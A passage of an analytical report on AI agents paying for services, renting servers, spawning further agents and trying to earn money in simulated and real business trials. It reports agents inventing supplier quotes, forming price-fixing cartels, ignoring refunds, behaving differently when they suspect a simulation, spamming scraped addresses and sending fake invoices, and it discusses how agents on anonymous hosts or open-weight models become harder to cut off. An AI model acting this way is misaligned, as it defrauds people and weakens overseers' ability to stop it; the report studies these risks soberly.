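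The payment history supports the sceptical end of that range. Between October and December 2025, the number of payments per paying wallet rose from 23 a month to 920, while the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 to 47,000. Volume then dropped sharply on 1 January 2026, the day the largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment. Some of the largest groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable heard that volumes had "materially tapered off" and asked whether incentives had inflated the early numbers.

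Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 entries for services on Base, but they directed payment to only 811 addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had received less than four dollars in total. These figures make it hard to accept Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the market has a broad base of sellers. They found 84,314 addresses receiving payments in a month, five for every buyer, but did not check whether the same people controlled more than one.

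Chainalysis found that, among wallets that made payments on at least two days, the share that received more money within 30 days of their first funding rose from 70.6% to 89.3% in under a year. It takes this as a sign of use beyond one-off trials. It also found that the median time between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, as wallstreet-online reports. People setting up agents for particular jobs would produce both changes, but so would an operator who fills hundreds of wallets by script and keeps topping them up.

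### Agents or scripts?

Even an honest purchase from an independent seller may not involve an AI agent, because x402 doesn't require a language model. A ten-line script that buys a weather report every hour goes through the same six steps as an agent that compared three weather services before choosing one, and both leave the same kind of record. Data providers still tend to label the payments by protocol. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used blockchain database, classifies them all as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

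Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money came from agents. He first removed wallets paying themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. He then applied two tests to the payers. The permissive test counted those whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required them to have done this for months and either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in a public registry of agents. Payers who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 since May 2025, and those who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. Hodge estimates that agents have recently spent $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

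Both tests assume that an agent shops around and so pays different prices. As Hodge acknowledges, many agents may do a single job and pay one service the same amount every time, and even the permissive test would miss them. A script that calls several services at different prices could also be counted as an agent. The range is therefore only a rough indication that agents account for a small part of x402 spending, and the true share could be higher.

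Ling and colleagues also measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where zero means equally active at every hour. Payers of the services in the catalogue had a median of 0.79, compared with 0.08 for the wallets making fictitious payments. The most believable customers were thus active at roughly human hours. This would fit agents and scripts that people start when they have work to do, which fall on the delegated side of the earlier table. An agent left to run by itself would probably be active day and night, so on this measure it would look like a wallet making fictitious payments.

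An investigator would need the scaffold's log to tell whether an agent's model initiated a purchase or a script made it on a schedule. The seller's records could confirm delivery. Neither record is on the blockchain, and usually only the person running the software has a copy of the log.

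## Renting servers and buying model access

An agent that can buy a data record for one cent can also rent a server for a few euros. Alby (2026), which makes bitcoin wallet software, publicised a case from February in which an agent rented a virtual private server, set up a second agent on it and bought that agent access to language models. The first agent paid for everything with bitcoin over the Lightning Network.

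### The Alby case

Both agents used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through chat apps such as Telegram. *Agents Unleashed*, an explainer on the software, describes a central gateway that connects to the user's applications and a set of text files that serve as memory between sessions. One file holds information about the user, another describes the agent, and a third contains the agent's rules.

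MEXC's *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted, sets out what the first agent did:

1. It found a hosting company that accepts Lightning payments and rented a VPS, paying from its own wallet. The company was LNVPS, and the reported price was €5.10 a month.
2. It installed the second agent on that server.
3. It bought model credits for the second agent, which got its own API credentials. The seller was PayPerQ, whose credits reportedly start at 10 cents.

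PayPerQ resells access to more than 500 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a single connection and charges customers for what they use.

The first agent installed free software on a second machine and gave that software a way to pay for answers from models that other companies run. It did not copy a model, although retellings call the second agent a "child", which makes the event sound like reproduction. The server's rent was paid for a month, but ten cents would keep an agent running nonstop for only about six minutes at the rate of about a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for M2.5.

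Roland Bewick, a core developer at Alby, was behind the case. The podcast notes *Self-Custody for You and Your AI* call it "his autonomous agent onboarding project". Jake, a podcaster who also interviewed him, describes an OpenClaw assistant that Bewick created for himself. It runs on an LNVPS server, pays PayPerQ for its models and can start new agents for jobs such as email and continuous research. Bewick had thus set out to make creating a second agent possible, although neither set of notes includes the instruction he typed.

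The notes also contain no record of who put the first bitcoin in the wallet. It was most likely Bewick or Alby, since there is no account of the agent earning anything beforehand. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* explains the usual arrangement. The owner opens a wallet, creates a connection to it using Nostr Wallet Connect, an open protocol that lets other software request payments, and gives the agent the secret for that connection. The connection can have a monthly budget, such as 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin). If Bewick's agent had this kind of wallet, he could presumably have cut off its access to the money by deleting the connection.

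Alby has a commercial reason to present the case as a breakthrough, but its claims are fairly modest. It calls the case an "experiment" and claims only the first recorded autonomous purchase by an AI at two companies, PayPerQ and LNVPS. MEXC adds that PayPerQ, which sold the model credits, confirmed that this was the first such purchase there. This is weak evidence, because PayPerQ lets people buy without an account and would have had trouble telling whether an earlier anonymous customer was an agent.

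MEXC's own version goes much further, claiming that "No human even knew it was happening" and that nobody had given the agents permission to spend the money. Neither claim fits a project that a wallet developer built to show agents paying for servers. MEXC also describes the second agent as independent of the first, shortly after explaining that child agents report their results to the agent that made them.

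According to MEXC, the agent itself decided that the second agent needed a separate server, then looked for a host. If true, this matters because it would take some planning. But Bewick could also have named LNVPS and PayPerQ in his instructions, or given the agent a program that handled most of the steps. A user called redshift posted the output of one such script, unconnected with Alby's project, that logs in to LNVPS with a private key, lists the servers already rented and offers to create another. The user writes that an agent with this script built in can top up its own server. The phrase "rented a server" covers both an agent that calls a ready-made script, which has one decision to make, and an agent that starts from a search engine, which has to find a host, compare plans, pay an invoice and configure a machine.

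### Hosting a scaffold and hosting a model

Reports that an agent has bought "its own compute" can mean one of two purchases. The agent in the Alby case rented a small server to run a scaffold, while companies elsewhere ran the models. An agent could instead rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models, and use them to run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the trained parameters for download.

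A server for a scaffold is cheap. Server4You's *Self-hosted AI assistant* advertises a VPS with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory for OpenClaw from $5.99 a month. Nervegna's *One Week Later with OpenClaw (prev. ClawdBot, prev. MoltBot)* puts the cost at €4 to €5 with the German host Hetzner and €60 to €100 with Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running the model continuously costs far more than the server. At a dollar an hour, it comes to $720 a month, or $30 if the agent works only an hour a day.

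The cost of running the model itself depends mainly on how much memory it needs. Suppose an open-weight model has 200 billion parameters and stores each in one byte. The parameters take up 200 GB, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Three 80 GB GPUs would leave little room for that text, so four is more realistic. GPU rental prices vary considerably between sellers and over time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, four GPUs cost $8 an hour, or $5,760 over a 30-day month. At $4 an hour each, they cost $11,520 a month.

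The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and needs about eight of the same GPUs.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost, running nonstop | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold on a VPS, model bought through a provider | About $726 | The host, the model provider, any reseller, whoever controls the wallet |
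| Scaffold and a 200-billion-parameter model on four rented GPUs | $5,760 to $11,520 | The GPU host, whoever controls the wallet |
| Scaffold and a trillion-parameter model on eight rented GPUs | $11,520 to $23,040 | The GPU host, whoever controls the wallet |

Running a model privately costs so much more because one agent leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused. A model provider's GPUs work on many customers' requests at once, and each customer pays for a share. An agent with four GPUs to itself pays for all of them, even while it waits for a web page to load. The difference would shrink if several agents shared the GPUs. At $8 an hour, eight agents running nonstop would each pay $1 an hour, the same as the provider's rate, if the GPUs could keep up. A private model therefore makes more financial sense for a group of agents than for the single pair in the Alby case.

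Running a small model is a cheaper way to avoid depending on a model provider. Server4You suggests dedicated servers for running models locally and offers one with 64 GB of memory from $79.99 a month, with an ordinary processor but no GPU listed. A model that fits in that memory would run slowly and be much weaker than the leading ones, so an agent using it would be harder to cut off but probably worse at its work.

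### Who can stop each kind of agent

LNVPS and PayPerQ can each cut off an agent set up like Bewick's. If LNVPS deletes the server, the scaffold and memory files are lost unless there is a copy elsewhere. If PayPerQ refuses to serve the agent, the scaffold keeps running but gets no responses from the model. A developer such as Anthropic or Google could also stop supplying PayPerQ, and someone, or possibly the agent, would then have to switch the scaffold to another model in the catalogue.

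A developer would find it harder to block a particular agent that buys access through PayPerQ. The company states in *Private access to your favorite AI models* that even a customer who pays by card is never linked to that card at the model provider. The developer would have to recognise the agent from the content of its requests or ask PayPerQ for help.

If an agent runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, the model's developer cannot intervene, because it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. The GPU host can still switch the machine off. The agent would then need another host, enough money to pay it, and a copy of the scaffold running somewhere to arrange the move. Downloading the 200 GB model again would take about 27 minutes at one gigabit per second, but finding a second company willing to rent four GPUs to an unidentified customer is likely to take longer.

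### What hosts ask of a customer

A new customer of a large cloud company such as Amazon Web Services normally provides an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and accepts a contract. The company then sets quotas on what the account can rent. Quotas for GPUs tend to be low or zero at first, and the customer has to request an increase and sometimes explain what the GPUs are for. An agent that has obtained an account may thus be able to start a small server within minutes but not rent the hardware for a large model.

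Billing arrangements largely explain why some providers need to know more about their customers than others. A large cloud usually charges after the customer has used the service, so in effect it lends the customer money and needs someone to pursue if the bill goes unpaid. Quotas limit the bill a new customer can run up and the damage from thieves who use stolen cards to mine cryptocurrency. A host that takes payment in advance has less need to know who is paying.

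Hosts that accept cryptocurrency differ in what they require from customers. Redshift's output shows that LNVPS accepts a login with a private key from Nostr, an open messaging protocol in which a user's identity is a pair of keys. A program can generate this pair itself, just as it can generate a wallet's key. BitLaunch requires only an email address and a password, according to its page *Buy a high-speed, private OpenClaw VPS with Bitcoin*, and takes payment only in cryptocurrency. Cloudzy doesn't ask for identity documents for its standard crypto payments, but it collects an email address and follows anti-money-laundering law if a case clearly calls for a review. A customer who has paid without showing documents could therefore still face questions later.

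*Self-Custody for You and Your AI* claims that agents cannot fill in CAPTCHAs, upload identity documents or wait for a verification email, so in practice they need hosts without identity checks. The point about documents is sound, but the one about email is much weaker. Bewick's own assistant handles email, and an agent that can read an inbox can find a verification link in it. Such an agent could probably register with BitLaunch or Cloudzy as well as with LNVPS.

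Bewick has another reason to avoid identity checks. He expects "really big problems" if everything an agent does is tied to its owner's name, and would rather give it a separate wallet, key pair and credit balance. Alby acted on similar views in January 2025, when it closed a wallet service that handled over a million transactions a month rather than seek a licence that would have required identity checks. Keeping an agent's accounts separate protects its owner's privacy but makes the owner harder to find if the agent harms someone. A host that has only a public key can close the server, but it can't tell an injured party whom to contact, and the customer could return with a new key a minute later. A ban is harder to evade at a company that has checked the customer's identity.

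### Opening a cloud account in a person's name

Large infrastructure companies have started to remove sign-up steps for agents while keeping a person responsible. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could create Cloudflare accounts, start paid subscriptions, register domain names and put applications online. Cloudflare designed the protocol with Stripe, which offers it to developers as Stripe Projects. The announcement advertises the service, but it also explains in some detail what the person and the agent each do.

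The person installs Stripe's command-line program, logs in to Stripe and asks an agent to build something, such as a website on a new domain. The rest has three parts:

1. **Discovery.** The agent requests a catalogue of services and chooses those that suit the task.
2. **Authorisation.** Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. If no Cloudflare account exists for that email address, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If there is one already, the user has to grant access to it.
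3. **Payment.** Stripe sends Cloudflare a token with which it can bill the user. The agent never sees the card number.

Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users* reports that provisioning takes a few minutes. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service. If the Stripe account has no payment method, the agent asks the user to add one. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

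The headline claim that agents can "create Cloudflare accounts" is accurate, but the account belongs to the user, so Cloudflare knows whom to bill and whom to hold responsible if the agent puts up a fraudulent website. Cloudflare and Stripe spare the agent from filling in forms by letting it use an identity that someone has already established. In the Alby case, the agent avoids forms because LNVPS does not ask for an identity, and the agent's sponsor does not appear in the transaction.

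An agent working for a person can get a server through that person's Stripe login without solving a CAPTCHA or uploading a document, so it doesn't need a host that skips identity checks. An agent with no sponsor, or one whose sponsor wants to stay anonymous, still needs such a host, for example LNVPS.

Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to vouch for them, as Stripe does, and gives the example of a company that makes a coding agent. How much this reveals about the person responsible will depend on what each platform checked when its users signed up. Stripe has reason to check carefully because it handles payments. A small start-up may have only an email address, although the payment method provides another way to trace the user.

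Besides Cloudflare, Stripe lists sellers such as Vercel, which hosts websites, and Neon, which runs databases. An agent can get most of what an ordinary web application needs from these sellers. It could also host itself on Cloudflare's Workers service, which Nervegna lists as a place to run OpenClaw for €5 a month plus the cost of the model. The default limit of $100 a month would cover only 50 hours of renting one GPU at $2 an hour, so an agent could not keep one running around the clock.

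### Bills that nobody planned

Renting differs from buying a data record because the charges continue until someone ends the rental. An agent can do exactly what its sponsor asked and still run up an unexpected bill. Suppose a developer asks an agent on a Friday evening to test a model on four GPUs that together cost $8 an hour. The test takes an hour, but the agent's session ends before it shuts the machine down. If the developer notices on Monday morning, after 63 hours of rental, the bill is $504 instead of $8. A VPS at €5.10 a month is easier to overlook and costs €61.20 over a year.

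Cloudflare anticipates a different mistake, in which an agent "goes a bit overboard" and buys dozens of domains. The default limit of $100 a month per provider is meant to contain this. If a domain costs $10, the agent can buy ten a month from one provider, though it could still spend $500 by using five providers. Cloudflare recommends that users who raise the limit set budget alerts, but an agent that works overnight can spend for hours before anyone reads one.

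Paying in advance prevents this kind of debt, but a sponsor who automates the refills can still lose more than planned. PayPerQ can top up a customer's balance from a connected wallet whenever the balance runs low, so an agent stuck in a loop could empty a wallet that has no spending limit.

Prepaid services can also shut an agent down unexpectedly. redshift's list included one running server marked "27 days" and another marked "stopped" with "0 days", apparently the time left on each. If an agent's only server runs out of paid time while the wallet is empty, the agent stops running and can't earn or request more money. A large cloud account with a card attached suits an agent that must not stop, though it may produce a surprising bill. A small prepaid balance is safer for an agent that its sponsor doesn't fully trust with money.

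The cost of the model also limits how many more agents an agent can set up. MEXC asks what will happen when an agent creates a hundred or a thousand children, each able to create its own. A hundred servers at €5.10 a month would cost €510 a month. But if all hundred agents ran nonstop at a dollar an hour, their models would cost $72,000 a month, and a thousand would cost $720,000. Idle agents would cost far less, but they would also do far less. MEXC thinks an agent can solve the shortage of funds by completing tasks for money. Each of the hundred agents running nonstop would have to earn about $24 a day from outsiders to pay for its model alone.

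## Earning money: benchmarks and trials with real customers

An agent's revenue is the money that outsiders pay it for something they want. Its earnings are what remains after the cost of supplying the goods, including stock, fees, refunds and human labour, so a business can have high revenue and still lose money.

Suppose an agent runs a drinks machine and sells 100 cans in a week at $2 each. The cans cost it $1.20 each, it refunds $10, and it pays someone $30 to restock the machine. Its revenue is $200, and its earnings before inference costs are $40.

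Claims about money-making agents often include sums that nobody paid for a product. Truth Terminal's bitcoin was a grant, and its tokens were gifts from people hoping for publicity. The developer of Lobstar Wilde, the bot that sent its tokens to a stranger, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in it, as he explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, writing as pashpashpash. SolanaFloor values the tokens the bot gave away at about $441,000, while Coinspeaker puts them at $250,000. The bot had no customers; the $50,000 was a sponsor's money, and the tokens' value was the market price of a token that people bought as a bet.

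Real sales can also overstate an agent's ability to earn money. Employees of an AI company may buy snacks from an AI shopkeeper because it amuses them, and the same shop might sell nothing elsewhere. Unpaid human work also inflates reported profit. If engineers spend ten hours a week restocking a machine and their time is worth $30 an hour, a reported weekly profit of $100 becomes a loss of $200 once their labor is counted.

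### A vending machine in simulation

The best-known test of whether an agent can run a business is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents simulated and real businesses to manage. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, such as ordering drinks or changing a price, but the agent has to keep making sensible decisions for months. Performance often deteriorated over long runs. Backlund and Petersson also point out that running the machine involves acquiring capital, an ability with dangerous uses as well as good ones.

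In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The simulation calculates sales from the price, the day, the season and the weather. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, reports that the agent also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, and that a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens. If both figures are right, tokens cost the agent $6,000 to $10,000 over the year, so the final balance already includes a rough inference cost.

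The agent can see only about 69,000 tokens of its history at a time. A full run would fill that window at least 870 times, so the agent has to rely on its own notes to remember, for example, which supplier cheated it months earlier.

Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent by its bank balance at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. This second version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

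The highest published score as of early August 2026 comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents each run one machine and compete for customers. Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Its rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Its balance was about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because that estimate is for a machine without AI competitors driving down prices.

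Opus 5 made some of this money dishonestly. It invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Over six runs it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. But the difference in refunds was only about $108 a run, or 1% of the final balance. It is harder to tell how much the false quotes and price-fixing were worth. TechRepublic writes that Sol "still won", which is consistent with Opus 5's higher average only if Sol won more of the individual runs.

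A newer model can score lower than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessors. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, often left its vending machine nearly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

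Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". On "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and Andon Labs suspects that this made the scaffold compress the model's history more often, which lost information. If the simulation charges for tokens, as the online summary states, their cost would also explain part of the worse result on "Max".

Opus 4.8 was also more honest than its predecessors, but most of its reported losses came from poor business decisions that had little to do with honesty. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, returned to deception and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Models in these tests often suspect that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because it expected to be penalised for it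 in the simulation, so it might behave differently in a business where it expected no penalty.

Other researchers have built simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers vending at several sites, argues that a final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded, and also measures performance at each site. The site-level results would help distinguish an agent that buys well from one that merely has a machine in a good location.

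### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agent doesn't have to find clients, just as it doesn't have to find customers in Vending-Bench, where the simulation supplies them. It gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

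At that rate, an agent that took on 40 jobs at $200 each would get paid for one. If each attempt cost $10 in inference, it would spend $400 to collect $200, and bad reviews would soon make it hard to find more clients. If clients accepted 20% of its work, it would collect $1,600 for the same $400.

The 2.5% figure is for agents from a year ago. The leading models have improved a great deal since then, so it isn't a good estimate of what agents can do in October 2026. Even a much higher score wouldn't show that agents can do a freelancer's whole job, which also includes finding clients, agreeing on a price and persuading them to pay.

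### Trading with real money

An agent that trades doesn't need to find clients. Trading profits are a poor fit for the definition of earning, since the other party usually isn't paying for a service, but an agent could still use the profits to rent a server.

Claw Times reports that in a contest between six leading models on a platform it calls NOV1.ai, GPT-5 lost 62% in 17 days. Claw Times is a weak source, and 17 days is too short for even a reliable ranking of the six to show much about their skill.

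Suppose each model's holdings typically rise or fall by 5% a day, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bought with borrowed money. Random daily movements partly cancel out, so the typical change over 17 days is about 5% × √17, or 21%. If six models with no skill traded independently, the best would on average finish about 26 percentage points ahead of the typical result, a lead that spectators might well mistake for skill.

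If one model really had an advantage of 0.2% a day, it would gain only 3.4% from it over 17 days, far less than the random movement. The contest would have to run for 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, for the advantage to reach twice the size of the random movement (solving 0.2*n* = 2 × 5 × √*n* for *n* days).

GPT-5's 62% loss is more informative than a first place would be, because with daily movements of 5%, bad luck alone would very rarely cause a loss that large. GPT-5 was probably taking much bigger risks than the example assumes or losing money steadily, for instance through trading fees. Seventeen days may therefore be long enough to identify a reckless trader.

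### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the vending business with real customers in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first shop lost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The instructions Anthropic published told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs charged it an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking, so its accounts included at least some of the cost of human labour.

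Claudius chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. The Decoder reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialty foods. But it gave discounts indiscriminately, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over with better tools in the next phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its offers then had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York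 and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. In one message, Seymour Cash celebrated a day with $408.75 in revenue and put the quarter's total at $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000, but miscalculated the difference by about $64. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also gave away revenue. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its manager. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

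Clothius, an agent that designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, was a more successful addition. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became easier when Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them. If the shop did not pay for the machine, part of that profit was a subsidy from Andon Labs.

Anthropic doesn't give a total profit for either phase or the cost of running the models. Staff stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and got the agents out of bad deals. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve its purchases. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who sometimes tried to trick Claudius but were also unusually keen to buy from it. Project Vend shows that a model with good tools and procedures can sell at a margin to customers it already has, but not that the shop could pay for its own staff and inference.

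Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the set-up in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### Andon Labs' other businesses

Andon Labs placed similar machines in the offices of other AI companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that seven machines had sold more than $14,000 in goods to over 500 people by that month. The agents ran on six different models, and none had made a meaningful profit, even with staff regularly intervening. These results overlap with Project Vend, since some of the examples come from an agent that calls its business "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its shop.

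Help from Andon Labs could be decisive. During a "Happy Hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits for $1,000, then asked to pay the bill with the credits, and the agent agreed. It also sold another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When somebody asked whether this was sustainable, the agent calculated that it had about $493,000 in costs and $40 in revenue, and asked Andon Labs for help. It eventually cancelled the orders. A human shopkeeper might have found it harder to back out of such promises.

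In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices, opening hours and hiring. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports spending of about $13,000 in the opening month, and early sales were only about $2,000. *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, published on iter.ca, describes few customers and two employees with apparently nothing to do. Luna said in an interview with Sherwood News that retail margins would cover the rent and other costs and "hopefully profit". That would take far more sales, because a shop with a 50% margin, for example, has to sell $2 of goods to cover each dollar of rent and wages.

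There are clearer figures for the Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in spring 2026, which is managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports over $4,000 in revenue in 14 days, but nearly a third came from two novelty deals, worth $952 and $317. In June, a visitor writing in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) saw the balance on a screen in the café. It had fallen 93.8% since 15 March, from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486.

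The fall in the balance may overstate the loss, since a new café has to buy equipment and stock it can keep using. But sales were far too low to pay for Mona's spending. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put them at just over $5,700 in May, when less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Some of the spending was wasteful. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

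Andon Labs formally employed everyone who worked at the café and calls the café a controlled experiment. It also works with the companies whose models it tests, so it has a stake in the results. Still, it publishes its agents' losses and blunders in detail, which a company trying to exaggerate what agents can earn would be unlikely to do.

Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, has more freedom than its vending agents. According to The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), Bengt has unlimited access to email and spending, along with a terminal for running commands. The agent's own website, Andon Labs' *Bengt*, lists a game it built in under an hour and an evaluation of a possible partnership with a games company. Either might lead to income, but the site gives no sales figures for the projects it describes.

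### Finding customers from nothing

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, gave an agent called Saul the much harder task of growing the business of an existing iPhone app in 24 hours. Saul ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a July summary of the trial in AI Daily Digest (2026), Saul had full control of a small computer and access to a real bank account. It spent $99.50 on testers and brought in no new revenue. It also sent unwanted messages to people who had signed up to try the app, and changed the price six times before making the app free. The trial ended with five new users and a loss of $447.

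GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the three models in the Vending-Bench Arena test that summer, so changes in the model can't explain why it did so much worse as Saul. The prompt and scaffold were different, though, and a day is very short compared with a simulated year. A person who took over an unknown app might well make no money on the first day either.

In a longer trial that September, Bottleneck Labs gave seven frontier models 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Each got a computer, a bank account with $300, a Stripe account, an email inbox and web access, but none earned any revenue, according to Build Fast with AI (2026).

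AI Daily Digest reports that the trial cost about $3,200, including some $2,800 for inference. Inference averaged $400 per model over three days, or about $5.56 an hour, more than five times the hourly rate that Qu and colleagues cite for a cheaper model. Each model started with $300 and did not have to pay for its own inference. If it had, the $300 would have lasted about 54 hours at the average rate, even with no other spending.

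Three days may be too short for an honest new business to make a sale, but a longer trial would have been expensive. At the same rate, each model would need about $12,000 in revenue over 90 days just to pay for its inference. A developer could lower the bill by using a cheaper model or running the agent only when there is work to do. One model, Muse, slept for more than 40 of the 72 hours, which presumably saved money but didn't lead to any sales.

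The agents often chose methods that were worse than doing nothing. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job-seekers from the forum Hacker News and sent them bulk messages. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers fake invoices totaling $12,431. If anyone had paid, the bank account would have shown income, but the agent wouldn't have earned it, because the buyer would have received nothing they wanted.

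### Why simulated profits are hard to repeat

| Trial | Model | Potential customers | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena, summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Simulated | None during the run | $11,182 average balance |
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Restocking, for a fee | A loss |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Mostly Anthropic staff | Purchases, stocking, help with bad deals | Few loss-making weeks |
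| Vending fleet, to August 2025 | Six models | Staff at AI and related companies | Ordering, restocking, regular intervention | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
| Stockholm café, March to June 2026 | Gemini | The public | Baristas | Balance down 93.8% |
| Saul, 24 hours, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone it could find | An existing app and bank account | $447 lost |
| Seven-model trial, 72 hours, September 2026 | Seven frontier models | Anyone they could find | Computers and accounts | No revenue, about $3,200 spent |

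Agents did best where somebody else had already found the customers. Vending-Bench generates sales automatically once the machine is stocked with reasonably priced goods. At Anthropic, hundreds of people walked past the machines and could order over Slack. Saul had to get strangers to notice an app, install it and pay for it. Vending-Bench thoroughly tests stocking shelves and setting prices, but those skills didn't help Saul win customers for the app.

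Real people were also harder to deal with than simulated ones. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund of Andon Labs argue in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that humans behave in ways that simulations don't prepare an agent for. In Project Vend, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius believed him, then confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO and announced that a human had won the job. Claudius also negotiated a deal on future onion prices, which US law forbids, until another employee warned it.

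Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which can lead them to give away profit to please customers. That explanation fits the discounts and the Happy Hour well, but it fits Opus 5 much less well, because that model ignored refund requests and lied to suppliers in the simulation. The instruction to outdo its rivals may have influenced Opus 5 more than a general tendency to please. A business needs an agent that can refuse bad deals and still honour valid refund requests, and neither the overgenerous shopkeepers nor Opus 5 did both.

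The office trials may make this vulnerability look worse than it would be elsewhere. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day to trick each of its agents, which few ordinary shops would face. But staff also rescued the agents from bad decisions, which makes the accounts look better than they should. Since these biases work in opposite directions, the published results can't show how much an unsupervised agent would make from ordinary customers.

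Agents that look for customers online can also get blocked. The developer of Lobstar Wilde reports that a friend who had just set up an OpenClaw agent lost access to LinkedIn the next day. Forums and social networks have defences against new accounts that post from data centres, so even an honest agent with a good product may have nowhere to announce it. It could pay for advertising, but only with its sponsor's money until it has customers.

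Qwen 3.8 ran into such a barrier when its email service limited how many messages it could send. It then turned to the fake invoices, which suggests why a service might not want to lift the limit for agents.

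## Tests that break resource acquisition into separate tasks

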